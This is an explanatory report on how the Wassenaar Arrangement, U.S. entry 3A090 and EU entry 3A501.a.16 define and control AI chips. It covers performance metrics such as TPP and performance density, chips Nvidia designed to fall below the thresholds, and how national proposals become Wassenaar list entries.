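# AI-chip export controls and the Wassenaar Arrangement: shared lists, national proposals and unilateral controls

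## The Wassenaar Arrangement and its control lists

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that agree on which weapons and which civilian goods with military uses should require permission to export. It began work in 1996 and has a small secretariat in Vienna. Its two lists give participating states a common description of these goods, but each state controls the listed items under its own law and makes its own decisions about buyers. Since 2022 the United States has controlled the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems without first getting the group's agreement, and some other states have begun to adopt matching controls outside the group.

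### Export controls and licences

An export control requires a seller to get the government's permission, called an export licence, before sending certain goods, software or know-how out of the country. In a chapter for the World Trade Organization, the Wassenaar Arrangement's Secretariat says that officials reviewing an application may consider the destination and the security of its region, the sensitivity of the item, and the end-user's credentials and declared use.

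Licences differ in breadth. An individual licence covers specified goods for a named end-user. A global licence lets a named exporter ship unrestricted quantities of specified goods to a set of countries or customers. A general licence gives similar permission to exporters at large, who may have to register and keep records. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Compilation of Best Practice Documents* (2018) includes the members' agreed, non-binding guidelines on all three. Listing an item therefore does not ban its export, and the control may barely affect an exporter with a general licence.

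Many of the goods in question are dual-use items, meaning goods, software or technology with both civilian and military uses. A fast processor can be used to forecast the weather or to help design a weapon, and the exporter may not know which. In a 2026 backgrounder, Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, distinguish controls on such items from trade sanctions. Export controls have traditionally applied to all recipients, for reasons of non-proliferation and security, while a sanction targets one state or end-user to change its behaviour. They think this distinction has blurred, for instance where the United States has used its controls as leverage in trade talks with China.

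An export control works poorly if another country sells a comparable product, because the buyer can go there instead. The first country's firms lose the order and the military capability spreads anyway. Governments with rival exporters therefore gain from restricting the same items at the same time, although each would gain more by continuing to sell while the others held back. They also have reason to distrust one another's proposals, because a control that falls mainly on a competitor's product helps the proposing country's own firms. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Wassenaar Arrangement* presents consultation between suppliers partly as a remedy for that suspicion.

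Evans (2009), in *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, found that international cooperation of this kind assumes governments can know whom to direct controls against, control the movement of technology between countries, and define the items to be controlled. Wassenaar's members have worked together mostly on the definitions. Their Cold War predecessors had less trouble agreeing on whom to target.

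### From CoCom to Wassenaar

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) worked from 1950 to 1994 to keep strategic goods from communist states. Its 17 members were Japan, Australia and most of NATO. According to NTI, its secretariat of about 30 people worked in an annex of the U.S. embassy in Paris. Like Wassenaar, CoCom was not based on a treaty, but its members could veto one another's proposed exports, as the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, points out.

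The end of the Cold War removed the reason for CoCom's East-West focus. According to the chronology in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), the 17 members agreed in November 1993 to wind CoCom up, and it ceased to exist on 31 March 1994, before they had a successor ready. Until then, they kept using its lists as the basis for national controls. Six states that had cooperated with CoCom from outside, including Sweden and Switzerland, joined the talks on a successor. Russia, Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, all former targets of CoCom's controls, joined in September 1995.

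On 19 December 1995, delegates meeting in Wassenaar, a suburb of The Hague, agreed to set up the new body. The first plenary meeting, in April 1996, broke off without consensus. It resumed in July, when 33 founding states adopted the Initial Elements, which remain the Arrangement's founding text. They applied the new lists from 1 November.

Since the change, participating states can no longer veto one another's sales, but any of them can still block a decision, including a change to the lists, because the Initial Elements require consensus. NTI describes list revisions as also free of any veto under Wassenaar, which is hard to reconcile with the founding text. The Arms Control Association reads the rule as allowing a single country to block any proposal. Russia has had this power since the beginning and, SIPRI reports, has lately been using it against new list items.

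### A purpose without a named target

The Wassenaar Arrangement's stated purpose is to promote transparency and responsibility in transfers of arms and dual-use items, "thus preventing destabilising accumulations". Its Secretariat describes these as build-ups of arms that could harm regional or international security. In 2001 members added the aim of keeping arms and dual-use items from terrorists.

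Unlike CoCom, the Wassenaar Arrangement formally has no adversary. Under its Initial Elements, it "will not be directed against any state or group of states" and is not to impede genuine civil trade. The same text provides for closer cooperation if a state's behaviour becomes "a cause for serious concern" to members, but members have never settled which states those are. The Arms Control Association adds that they do not agree on what makes a transfer destabilising. A government worried about AI chips in China can therefore obtain, at most, a control-list entry that describes the chip. Each exporting state still decides whether a Chinese buyer can have it.

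A Plenary of all participating states takes the Arrangement's decisions, normally once a year in December, under a rotating chair. Below it, a General Working Group deals with policy, and over the year an Experts Group works through proposals to amend the control lists. Licensing and enforcement officers hold a separate annual meeting. The members keep their deliberations confidential, so outsiders mostly learn the results from a short statement by the chair.

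The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports a typical set of changes. Members updated entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, and removed some temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that no longer had military significance. None of the listed changes concerned AI chips. In 2026 South Korea took over as chair of the Plenary, while the Netherlands continued to chair the Experts Group, so two states with a large stake in chip-making hold the posts most closely involved with the lists. The December 2026 Plenary marks the Arrangement's thirtieth anniversary.

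### How to read the lists

The Munitions List has 22 main entries for items specially designed for military use, such as tanks, warships and ammunition. The List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies is longer, with more than 1,000 items in nine numbered categories. Category 3 is electronics and category 4 is computers. The others are special materials (1), materials processing (2), telecommunications and information security (5), sensors and lasers (6), navigation (7), marine equipment (8), and aerospace and propulsion (9).

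Each category has the same five lettered groups:

- A: systems, equipment and components
- B: test, inspection and production equipment
- C: materials
- D: software
- E: technology, in the sense of the know-how to develop, produce or use an item

A chip belongs in 3.A, a machine for making chips in 3.B, and the know-how for producing either in 3.E. A complete computer belongs in 4.A.

A control list entry is a technical description of items that need an export licence, and its number shows where it is in the list. In the December 2022 edition of the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022), entry 3.A.1.a.9 is in category 3, group A, item 1, under letter a for integrated circuits, at number 9. Its full text is "Neural network integrated circuits". Most nearby entries include numerical limits. The next one, for custom chips whose function is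 unknown, covers only those with more than 1,500 terminals, an operating frequency above 3 GHz, or a signal delay below a set limit.

Governments that copy the lists into law often reformat the item numbers. In the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/1749* (2020), 3.A.1.a becomes 3A001.a. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the U.S. Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces dual-use export rules, uses the same format. Readers who know the Wassenaar numbering can still recognize a national addition by its number. For example, the U.S. entry for AI chips is 3A090, and group 3.A of the Wassenaar list has no item 90.

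To qualify for the Dual-Use List, an item should be a major or key element in making, using or improving military capabilities. Members then apply further criteria from the Wassenaar Arrangement's compilation: whether states outside the group can supply the item (foreign availability), whether governments can control its export effectively, whether members can specify it clearly and objectively, and whether another regime already covers it. Foreign availability is a difficult criterion for chips because the case for listing members' products weakens as non-members improve their own.

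Members place the items they regard as most serious on two shorter lists. The Sensitive List contains items from the Dual-Use List that are key elements of advanced conventional military capabilities, and the Very Sensitive List contains items from the Sensitive List that are essential to the most advanced of those capabilities. In the 2022 edition, the electronics on the Sensitive List were certain high-power microwave amplifiers and transistors, and atomic clocks for use in space, with related software and know-how. The only computers on it were radiation-hardened. General-purpose processors were not on the Sensitive List, and therefore could not be on the Very Sensitive List. Their absence affects what members tell one another about chip sales.

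### Who decides on a sale

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on what is listed, and each government decides under its own law whom to license. The Arrangement's Initial Elements make the decision to permit or refuse a transfer "the sole responsibility of each Participating State". Members must share only information with one another, and how much they must share depends on the list.

| Exports to non-members | Ordinary dual-use items | Sensitive and Very Sensitive items |
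|---|---|---|
| Licences refused | Totals, twice a year | Case by case, within 60 days |
| Licences granted | No routine report | Totals, twice a year |
| Licence granted although another member refused an essentially identical deal in the past three years | No report | Notice to all members within 60 days |

The suggested contents of a refusal report for ordinary items include the destination country, the number of units and the reason for refusal, but not the buyer's name. For sensitive items, they include the consignee and the end-user. Under the 2022 lists, a state that licensed a processor for a customer another member had refused had no duty to report the licence. Even where that duty applies, one member's refusal does not oblige the others to refuse.

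The Secretariat calls the Arrangement's decisions "politically binding", which means that governments commit to them but no court can enforce them. NTI notes that the regime has no formal mechanism to enforce compliance. Some members have also read their commitment narrowly. According to a footnote in the July 2014 version of the Initial Elements, Russia and Ukraine regard the Dual-Use List as a "reference list" to help in selecting goods. The footnote also named France until 2009, when France asked the Plenary to remove its name.

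The Wassenaar lists get their legal force from national or EU law. The European Commission's *List of dual-use items referred to in Article 3 of this Regulation* (2025) combines the Wassenaar entries with those of the nuclear, missile and chemical-biological regimes, in a regulation that binds exporters in every EU member state. The Commission adopted that version in September 2025, three months before Wassenaar's members agreed their next set of changes. Such lags are normal. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page, which gives the December 2025 edition as the current one, the date an amendment takes effect may vary from state to state.

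Governments also use these sensitivity categories differently. The UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025) uses WS and WVS to mark items from the Sensitive and Very Sensitive Lists. BIS explained in *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies*, a page archived in 2008, that it had withdrawn very sensitive items from several licence exceptions (rules that let exporters ship without applying for a licence), except for certain exports to the European Union, Japan and Canada.

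A state may also control items that are not on the lists. In a 2003 statement on unlisted items, members reserved the right to restrict exports "for other reasons of public policy", taking the Arrangement's principles into consideration. A government can at least cite that statement in support of a unilateral control, which is one imposed without agreement in a multilateral regime.

### Members, non-members and the chip supply chain

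Nine states have joined the 33 founders, most recently India, which members agreed to admit in December 2017. The 42 members listed on the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page include the United States, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Germany, the United Kingdom and Russia, but not China or Taiwan. An applicant must produce or export arms or industrial equipment, follow the main non-proliferation agreements and run effective export controls. Admission also requires consensus, which is an obstacle to any proposal to admit China.

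States outside the Arrangement nevertheless use its lists, though they have no vote on what is added. In *General Debate Statement*, Molnár (2026), speaking as head of the Secretariat, offered the lists to non-members as "a public good" and counted 45 partner countries with which the Arrangement holds regular talks. Bromley and Maletta likewise describe the regimes' lists as a primary reference for many states outside them.

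The Arrangement's membership only partly matches the AI-chip supply chain. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design AI chips and pay contract manufacturers, or foundries, to make them. The most important foundry is TSMC, whose most advanced plants are in Taiwan; Samsung in South Korea is an alternative. AI chips also need stacks of fast memory beside the processor, which come mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Foundries and memory makers buy their machines from ASML in the Netherlands, the only commercial supplier of the lithography tools that print the finest circuits, from Tokyo Electron in Japan, and from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States. Most of the leading designers, memory makers and machine makers are therefore based in member states, but TSMC is based in Taiwan, which is not a member. China, also outside the Arrangement,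 has its own companies at every stage, including Huawei in design and SMIC in manufacture. Russia has no company of comparable importance at any stage, but as a member it can block a chip entry just as the United States or the Netherlands can.

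## How a control list defines an AI chip

An exporter has to work out whether a product is on a control list before shipping it. A licensing officer and a customs officer may later check the answer, and all three should reach the same one. The term "AI chip" is too vague for that, because the processors that train language models are closely related to those that render video games, and an ordinary phone contains circuits for running small neural networks. List writers therefore look for a measurable parameter, a property that an exporter can find on a datasheet and that rises with the capability the government worries about.

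The parameter is only a proxy for military usefulness. Governments can choose one that measures the wrong kind of computing, or set a threshold that commercial chips soon exceed, and the current lists contain examples of both.

### The entries agreed by consensus

Entry 3A001.a.9 covers neural network integrated circuits but sets no parameter and does not define the term. The wording dates from the 1990s, when it suggested specialised hardware built to imitate nerve cells. The nearest definition is in the computer category, where 4A004.b covers "neural computers". The European Commission's 2025 list defines these as devices that mimic neurons and whose hardware can change the weights and number of the connections between its components in response to earlier data.

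A modern AI chip multiplies large tables of numbers very quickly. Its "neurons" and the weights between them exist only as values in memory, which software updates while the chip's wiring stays the same. An exporter who reads 3A001.a.9 literally might apply it to every phone processor with an AI accelerator, while one who reads it alongside 4A004.b might apply it to almost nothing on sale. The EU's drafters do not seem to have relied on 3A001.a.9 for AI chips, since their note under it refers readers to a separate entry, 3A501.a.16, for very fast chips.

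Entry 4A003 does have a number, but for another kind of computing. It covers digital computers with an adjusted peak performance (APP) above 70 weighted teraflops (WT), and assemblies that combine processors to pass that limit. For the related software and know-how the limit is 24 WT. A teraflop is a trillion floating-point operations a second, that is, additions or multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. The United States adopted the formula in April 2006, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). To calculate APP, an exporter takes these steps:

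1. For each processor, count the floating-point additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more that it can perform in one clock cycle.
2. Divide that count by the length of the cycle. The result is the processor's peak rate, R.
3. Multiply R by a weight, W, which is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other.
4. Add up the results: APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ.

A vector processor has built-in instructions for calculating on whole arrays of numbers at once. It qualifies for the higher weight only if it has at least two vector units and at least eight vector registers (small internal stores), each holding 64 or more numbers. Such designs once dominated scientific supercomputing.

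APP suits the work that worried governments when they adopted it, such as simulating a nuclear explosion or the airflow over a missile. Small rounding errors build up in these simulations, so programmers want 64-bit precision. Neural networks tolerate far less precise numbers, so developers train and run them mostly with 16, 8 or 4 bits, and none of that arithmetic counts towards APP. A chip that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic has a rate of zero under the formula, however fast it is at AI.

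Nvidia's published figures show that 64-bit speed and AI speed no longer rise together. A server with eight A100 chips (2020) reaches 156 teraflops at 64 bits, which gives an APP of about 47 WT. Eight H100s (2022) reach about 536 teraflops, or 161 WT, well over the limit. Eight B300s (2025) are several times faster than eight H100s at AI work but reach only about 10 teraflops at 64 bits, or 3 WT. Nvidia gave up most of the 64-bit circuitry to make room for low-precision arithmetic. These calculations use the 0.3 weight and assume that the eight chips share memory, which is a condition for adding their speeds together. With the 0.9 weight, the B300 server would still score only 9 WT.

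The formula's second limitation is that exporters do not add together processors that communicate over a local area network or through software. A data centre with ten thousand networked chips therefore counts as many separate computers, even if its operator uses all the chips to train a single model.

### Total processing performance

The U.S. entry for AI chips, 3A090, dates from October 2022 and measures the arithmetic that neural networks mostly consist of. The basic step is the multiply-accumulate: take two numbers, multiply them, and add the product to a running total (D = A × B + C). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the full text of the entry, including this definition:

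TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip

Total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions, and bit length is the length of the longest input to the multiplication. The factor of 2 follows the industry habit of counting the multiplication and the addition separately, so in practice an exporter can multiply the speed on the datasheet by the bit length.

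Nvidia gives the A100's speed as 312 teraflops at 16 bits, which is 156 trillion multiply-accumulates a second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. At 8 bits the chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so the TPP is the same. If the formula left out bit length, the A100's score would be twice as high at 8 bits as at 16.

BIS added notes to the entry to settle a few ambiguities. If a chip's TPP differs by bit length, the highest one counts. The B300's TPP is about 36,000 at 8 bits and 54,000 at 4 bits, so the 54,000 figure applies. Chipmakers also often advertise speeds for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a table. These speeds are typically double the ordinary, or "dense", ones, and the notes require the dense figure. The H100's dense speed is about 1,979 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, which gives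 a TPP of roughly 15,800.

Determining TPP requires no laboratory test, because the notes allow the use of the highest rate claimed in the manufacturer's literature. TPP reflects only peak arithmetic speed. It does not include how fast a chip can fetch data from memory or exchange it with other chips, and either can limit an AI system's performance.

### Performance density and the current U.S. thresholds

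The first version of 3A090 covered chips that met two conditions: arithmetic performance equivalent to a TPP of at least 4,800, and links to other chips that could carry at least 600 gigabytes a second in total. The A100 met both. Nvidia responded with the A800 for Chinese customers, an A100 with its main links cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, and then with the H800, an H100 with its links cut from 900 to 400. Both new chips kept their full speed for AI arithmetic but did not meet the second condition.

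A year later, BIS replaced that paragraph with two simpler ones, .a and .b, in the Federal Register rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The new paragraphs dropped the condition about links, so TPP alone was now enough to bring the A800 and H800 within the entry. BIS also added performance density, because a buyer could otherwise order many small chips, each under the TPP limit, and wire them together.

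Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Only some of the silicon counts: logic chips made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that foundries use for processes of about 16 nanometres and below. A designer therefore cannot dilute the figure by adding cheap silicon from an older production line. The thresholds for processors are:

| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
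|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The figure of 5.92 may come from the size of large AI chips. A chip with a TPP of exactly 4,800 and a density of 5.92 would have an area of 811 square millimetres, close to the size of an A100 or H100 and not far below the largest chip that a lithography machine can print in one piece. Paragraph a.2 thus covers smaller chips with at least as much performance per square millimetre. For example, a 300-square-millimetre chip with a TPP of 1,800 has a density of 6.0 and belongs in a.2, although it has little more than a third of the A100's speed.

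Paragraph .b covers weaker chips and controls them less strictly. A data-centre chip in .b can qualify for a licence exception that is not available for one in .a.

Both paragraphs exclude chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centres, as long as the TPP is below 4,800. Such chips fall under 3A090.a if their TPP is 4,800 or more, though they may qualify for the same exception. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, has a TPP of about 5,300 and is therefore on the list. Nvidia produced a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

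Otherwise the kind of processor makes no difference. The notes mention graphics processors, tensor processors, neural processors, programmable logic and custom chips, among others. The companion entry 4A090 covers computers that contain such chips. Some servers belong in other parts of the U.S. list, for example under information security because they encrypt data. In 2023 BIS therefore added a paragraph ending in .z to nine entries to cover products that reach the AI-chip thresholds. Without those paragraphs, a server full of H100s could have fallen under a less restrictive entry because it had an encryption feature.

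The last paragraph, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside an AI processor. It applies to stacks that deliver more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, a threshold that every stack in production exceeded when BIS introduced it in late 2024. It does not apply to memory already packaged with a processor if the main function of the package is processing.

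An exporter needs to know the chip's specifications to work out these figures. A foundry that manufactures someone else's design may not know them, and a customer could lie about the TPP. Since January 2025 BIS has told foundries and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a and is for data centres. A datasheet from an approved or authorized designer can rebut the presumption, as can an attestation that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors, if it comes from the foundry that packages the chip or from an approved packaging company. For comparison, the A100 has about 54 billion. The foundry can estimate the transistor count without the customer's help by multiplying the chip's area by the number of transistors that its process fits into a square millimetre.

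Designers from Taiwan and certain allied countries could count as authorized without applying for approval until 13 April 2026, a deadline that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) later extended. In November 2026 the agency tightened the presumption again with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which leaves designers in places that need a licence for AI chips fewer ways to overcome it. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" (SI) in place of AI. Its summary lists no change to the performance thresholds of 3A090.

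### The EU entry

The EU added its own AI-chip entry, 3A501.a.16, to its control list in November 2025. The entry covers integrated circuits with one or more digital processing units and a total processing performance (TPP) of 6,000 or more. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* says the update included items on which members of the export-control regimes could not agree unanimously.

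The definition of TPP matches the American one almost word for word, including the explanation of the factor of 2 and the rule on sparse calculations. But the entry is much shorter. It does not use performance density or have a second tier for weaker chips, and its notes do not exclude products outside the data centre. 3A501 also has no paragraph for high-bandwidth memory.

The EU seems to have made a mistake when it borrowed the U.S. notes. Those notes give two examples of chips that just reach the U.S. threshold of 4,800, one with 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and one with 300 trillion at 16 bits. The EU version changes the first figure to 750 trillion, which correctly gives the EU threshold of 6,000, but leaves the second at 300 trillion, and 300 × 16 is still 4,800. The second figure should be 375 trillion. The error matters for the A100, which performs 312 trillion operations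 a second at 16 bits. That is enough to reach the EU threshold according to the example, but the formula gives 4,992, about a thousand points short. The formula and the threshold in the entry itself ought to prevail over a faulty example, but a cautious exporter might want to ask the licensing authority.

Entry 4A507, the EU's counterpart for computers, covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain at least one chip specified by 3A501.a.16. Because it has no threshold for the machine as a whole, it covers a desktop computer with a single chip of TPP 6,500 but not a server with eight chips of TPP 5,000, whose combined TPP is 40,000. Related entries also control software for developing or producing the covered computers and the know-how for making and using them.

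The EU updated the list again on 20 November 2026. AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a summary by a German trade-software company, reports that the new edition adds integrated circuits, position encoders and power switches to 3A501, and several kinds of chip-making equipment to 3B501. AEB does not specify which circuits were added or mention any change to the 6,000 threshold.

### The same chips under both lists

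The table applies the U.S. thresholds and the EU's 2025 entry to six Nvidia products. The TPP and density figures are calculated from published or reported specifications, with some rounding.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | U.S. 3A090 | EU 3A501.a.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 (data centre, for China) | 2,368 | 2.9 | No | No |
| A100 (data centre, 2020) | 4,992 | 6.0 | Yes, a.1 and a.2 | No |
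| RTX 4090 (gaming, 2022) | 5,300 | 8.7 | Yes, exception possible | No |
| RTX 5090 (gaming, 2025) | 6,700 | 8.9 | Yes, exception possible | Yes |
| H100 (data centre, 2022) | 15,800 | 19 | Yes, a.1 and a.2 | Yes |
| B300 (data centre, 2025) | 54,000 | Over 30 | Yes, a.1 and a.2 | Yes |

Some well-known products fall in the gap between 4,800 and 6,000. A dealer in Germany who sends an A100 to a customer outside the EU needs no licence under 3A501.a.16, while a dealer in California must comply with 3A090.a. The German dealer may still have to follow U.S. rules, which can apply abroad to chips of American design or manufacture, so the gap would matter most for a chip made entirely without U.S. technology.

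The U.S. entry also covers chips with a TPP below 4,800 if their performance density is high enough, while the EU entry has no comparable rule. Any chip that meets the EU threshold of 6,000 also meets the U.S. threshold of 4,800. But the EU entry can be stricter on consumer products. Its notes have no special provision for gaming cards, so on the face of the text an RTX 5090 needs the same permission as an H100.

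### Chips made to fit

With a threshold, a chip with a TPP of 2,400 may need an export licence when one with a TPP of 2,399 may not. A company with customers abroad will give up some performance to stay below the threshold if the less powerful chip still sells.

In response to the 2023 thresholds, Nvidia prepared three data-centre chips for China, and by their reported specifications each one avoided a different limit. The H20's TPP of 2,368 is just under the 2,400 in paragraph b.1. The L20's TPP of about 1,900 is high enough for the density test in b.2 to apply, but its density of 3.14 is just under the 3.2 limit. The L2 exceeds that density limit, but its TPP of about 1,540 is below the 1,600 at which the density tests begin.

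Performance density made the controls harder for Nvidia to design around. The A800 and H800 lost none of their speed for AI arithmetic, but the H20 has about 15 per cent of the H100's. The H20 also needs a large piece of silicon to keep its density down, because at a TPP of 2,368, any chip smaller than 740 square millimetres would have a density of 3.2 or more and fall under b.2. Nvidia in effect had to use a full-size chip and leave most of its capacity idle.

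The H20 was a better product than its TPP suggests. Because BIS had dropped the condition on links, Nvidia could give it the H100's full link speed of 900 gigabytes a second. Its memory was faster than the H100's, at about 4,000 gigabytes a second against 3,350. Memory speed matters a great deal when a trained model is producing text, because the chip has to read the model's weights repeatedly, leaving its arithmetic units idle much of the time. A chip with a low TPP can therefore still be good at running models. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the U.S. government had told it to get a licence for the H20 anyway, and for any other chip with the same memory or link speeds. The government instructed the company directly, without changing 3A090.

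The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) included memory bandwidth in the next thresholds it set for China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. These chips remain on the control list, and the thresholds affect only how officials review applications. The rule gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. By AMD's specifications, the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second, so BIS appears to have fitted the thresholds to existing products.

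Other conditions in that rule make it hard to design a chip to fit the new threshold. The product must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out in January 2026, and shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers. A variant made only for China would meet neither condition. Applicants must explain any change in the chip's specifications since its launch. An independent American laboratory must also check samples before export, so BIS no longer relies on the manufacturer's brochure alone.

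### How thresholds age

The A100 had a TPP of 4,992 in 2020 and the B300 has 54,000, an almost elevenfold increase in about five years, or a doubling roughly every year and a half. BIS has not changed the 4,800 threshold since setting it in 2022. The threshold was then just below the A100's TPP and about 30 per cent of the H100's, and it is now 9 per cent of the B300's.

A frozen threshold suits a government that wants to hold a rival at a fixed level while its own industry advances, because the restriction becomes more severe every year. If the aim is to identify the few products with special military importance, the threshold becomes less accurate as ordinary goods pass it. The RTX 5090, a gaming card above the EU's threshold of 6,000, went on sale in January 2025, ten months before that threshold took effect.

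Wassenaar's members have dealt with the same problem in 4A003 by repeatedly raising the limit. It was 0.75 WT when the United States adopted the APP formula in 2006 and is now 70 WT, more than ninety times as high. Each increase needed consensus, but it released products from control, which exporters generally welcome.

The November 2026 U.S. rule uses TPP in a new way that will become outdated even faster. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data centre, or a group of linked ones, may provide Chinese and certain other companies with up to 12,000,000 TPP of computing power in total before a licence requirement applies. That is about 760 H100s but only 220 B300s, and the number of chips will fall again with the next generation.

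BIS has scheduled increases for one figure in 3A090, the transistor count that foundries use. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit of 30 billion rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The entry has no scheduled increases for TPP or performance density, so those thresholds will stay the same until BIS writes another rule.

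## How a national proposal becomes a Wassenaar entry

To change the Wassenaar lists, a government submits a written proposal and tries to get every other participating state to accept it, normally in a cycle that runs from February to December. The members publish the changes they agree on but very little about the negotiations. Two confidential U.S. diplomatic cables, later released by WikiLeaks, describe the bargaining in unusual detail. A cable from the U.S. mission in Vienna (October 2008) covers that autumn's Experts Group meeting, and a second cable (July 2009) covers a round of technical meetings the following June. Both give only the American side, and they describe a period when Russia and the Western members still worked together fairly well.

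### From a national draft to the December plenary

A member government first drafts the proposal domestically. In the United States, the Departments of State, Commerce and Defense work out the text with advice from companies that make the product. BIS has standing committees of outside experts for this purpose, and U.S. law requires one of them to look for technologies that may develop over the next five or ten years. Drafting can take any amount of time, and some governments do it more thoroughly than others. In 2008, the American delegation complained that poorly prepared British proposals had taken up much of the Experts Group's time.

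Delegations submit their proposals in about February. The United States submitted 17 in 2008. Each proposal has a number with a country code, such as US017 for an American proposal on programmable chips and JP005 for a Japanese one on custom integrated circuits. The Experts Group first discusses the proposals in the spring and returns to the unresolved ones in September. Of the 52 changes it agreed in 2008, it settled 13 before the two-week autumn meeting and 39 during it. Thirty-one of the Arrangement's then 40 member states attended at least part of that meeting.

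Smaller working groups discuss the harder texts between the two rounds, and much of their work is about single words. In June 2009, five company representatives, three of them German, joined a discussion of machines that measure precision parts. The largest open question was whether the accuracy limit should refer to a machine's "tested" or "specified" performance. BIS later faced a similar choice with AI chips and let exporters rely on the manufacturer's published figures.

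Company experts also defend their own products. When the United States proposed a control on kits that turn ordinary vehicles into driverless ones, the British delegation brought the founder of AB Dynamics, a British maker of such systems. According to the 2009 cable, which gives the American side, the British accepted the company's arguments without question. The Americans privately told the British delegation that it seemed happy to control U.S. dual-use goods but not British ones.

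A delegation that cannot yet accept or reject a text may enter a "study reserve", which withholds its consent while its government considers the matter. Russia did this in September 2008 because its delegates had no instructions on a Japanese proposal. They had been instructed to support an American proposal, but the United States had withdrawn it in favour of the Japanese one. Russia was the only country holding up agreement, and the Americans expected it to join within weeks.

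Delegations also help one another. The Americans supplied wording that saved a British proposal on explosives detectors, partly to build goodwill. Two private meetings with the Japanese produced four of that autumn's six agreements on electronics.

The Experts Group sends agreed texts to the December Plenary as recommendations, so an uncontroversial proposal takes about ten months from submission to decision. The group can carry unresolved proposals over to the next year. The Plenary can also approve a text between meetings through a silence procedure, in which it passes unless a state objects before a deadline. The pandemic interrupted the annual cycle in 2020, when, according to NTI, members cancelled all their meetings and the 2019 lists stayed in force.

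### From the plenary to national law

Members used to take several months to publish the lists they had agreed. According to NTI's chronology, the lists agreed in December 2014 came out in March 2015, and those agreed in December 2015 came out in April 2016. Members now publish much faster, and the 2022 edition is dated the last day of the Plenary.

The lists then have to enter national or EU law, and this step varies most.

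| Decision | Adopted by | Change | In law | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2005 | United States | New formula for computer speed | April 2006 | 4 months |
| December 2018 | United States | Five emerging technologies | May 2019 | 5 months |
| December 2018 | United States | Remaining changes | September 2020 | 21 months |
| December 2019 | United States | Six emerging technologies | October 2020 | 10 months |
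| December 2021 | United States | Four emerging or foundational technologies | August 2022 | 8 months |
| December 2021 | United States | Remaining changes | February–March 2023 | 14–15 months |
| December 2022 | United States | Dual-use and munitions changes | October 2023 | 10 months |
| December 2024 | EU | Annual update | November 2025 | 11 months |
| December 2025 | EU | Annual update | November 2026 | 11 months |

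Most of the American dates come from notices by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, including *Export Regulations Updated to Reflect Multilateral Regime Changes* on the 2018 decisions and *Dual-Use Export Controls Updated* on the 2022 decisions. BIS has often put the technologies it considers most urgent in a separate, earlier rule and left the rest for later.

The EU follows a steadier timetable. For the 2025 update, the European Commission (2025) sent documents to the European Parliament and the Council on 5 June and consulted the member states' coordination group a week later. It adopted the text in September and published it in November, after a two-month period for objections. *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes the same sequence for the next update. Both updates also included items that Wassenaar's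 members had not agreed on.

Because of these delays, a government proposing a chip threshold has to set it for chips that are not yet on sale. A proposal submitted in February 2027 could enter the Wassenaar list that December and EU law around November 2028, 21 months after submission. If leading AI chips keep doubling in speed every year and a half, they will be more than twice as fast by then.

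### The selection criteria applied to an AI chip

The states negotiating the Wassenaar Arrangement adopted the criteria for choosing dual-use items in 1994, before the Arrangement was created, and members amended them in 2004 and 2005. A footnote in the Arrangement's *Best Practice Documents* (2018) ties the test of military importance to capabilities on the Munitions List. The four other criteria (foreign availability, effective control, clear specification and overlap with other regimes) have no weights or threshold, so a delegation can cite whichever one suits its position.

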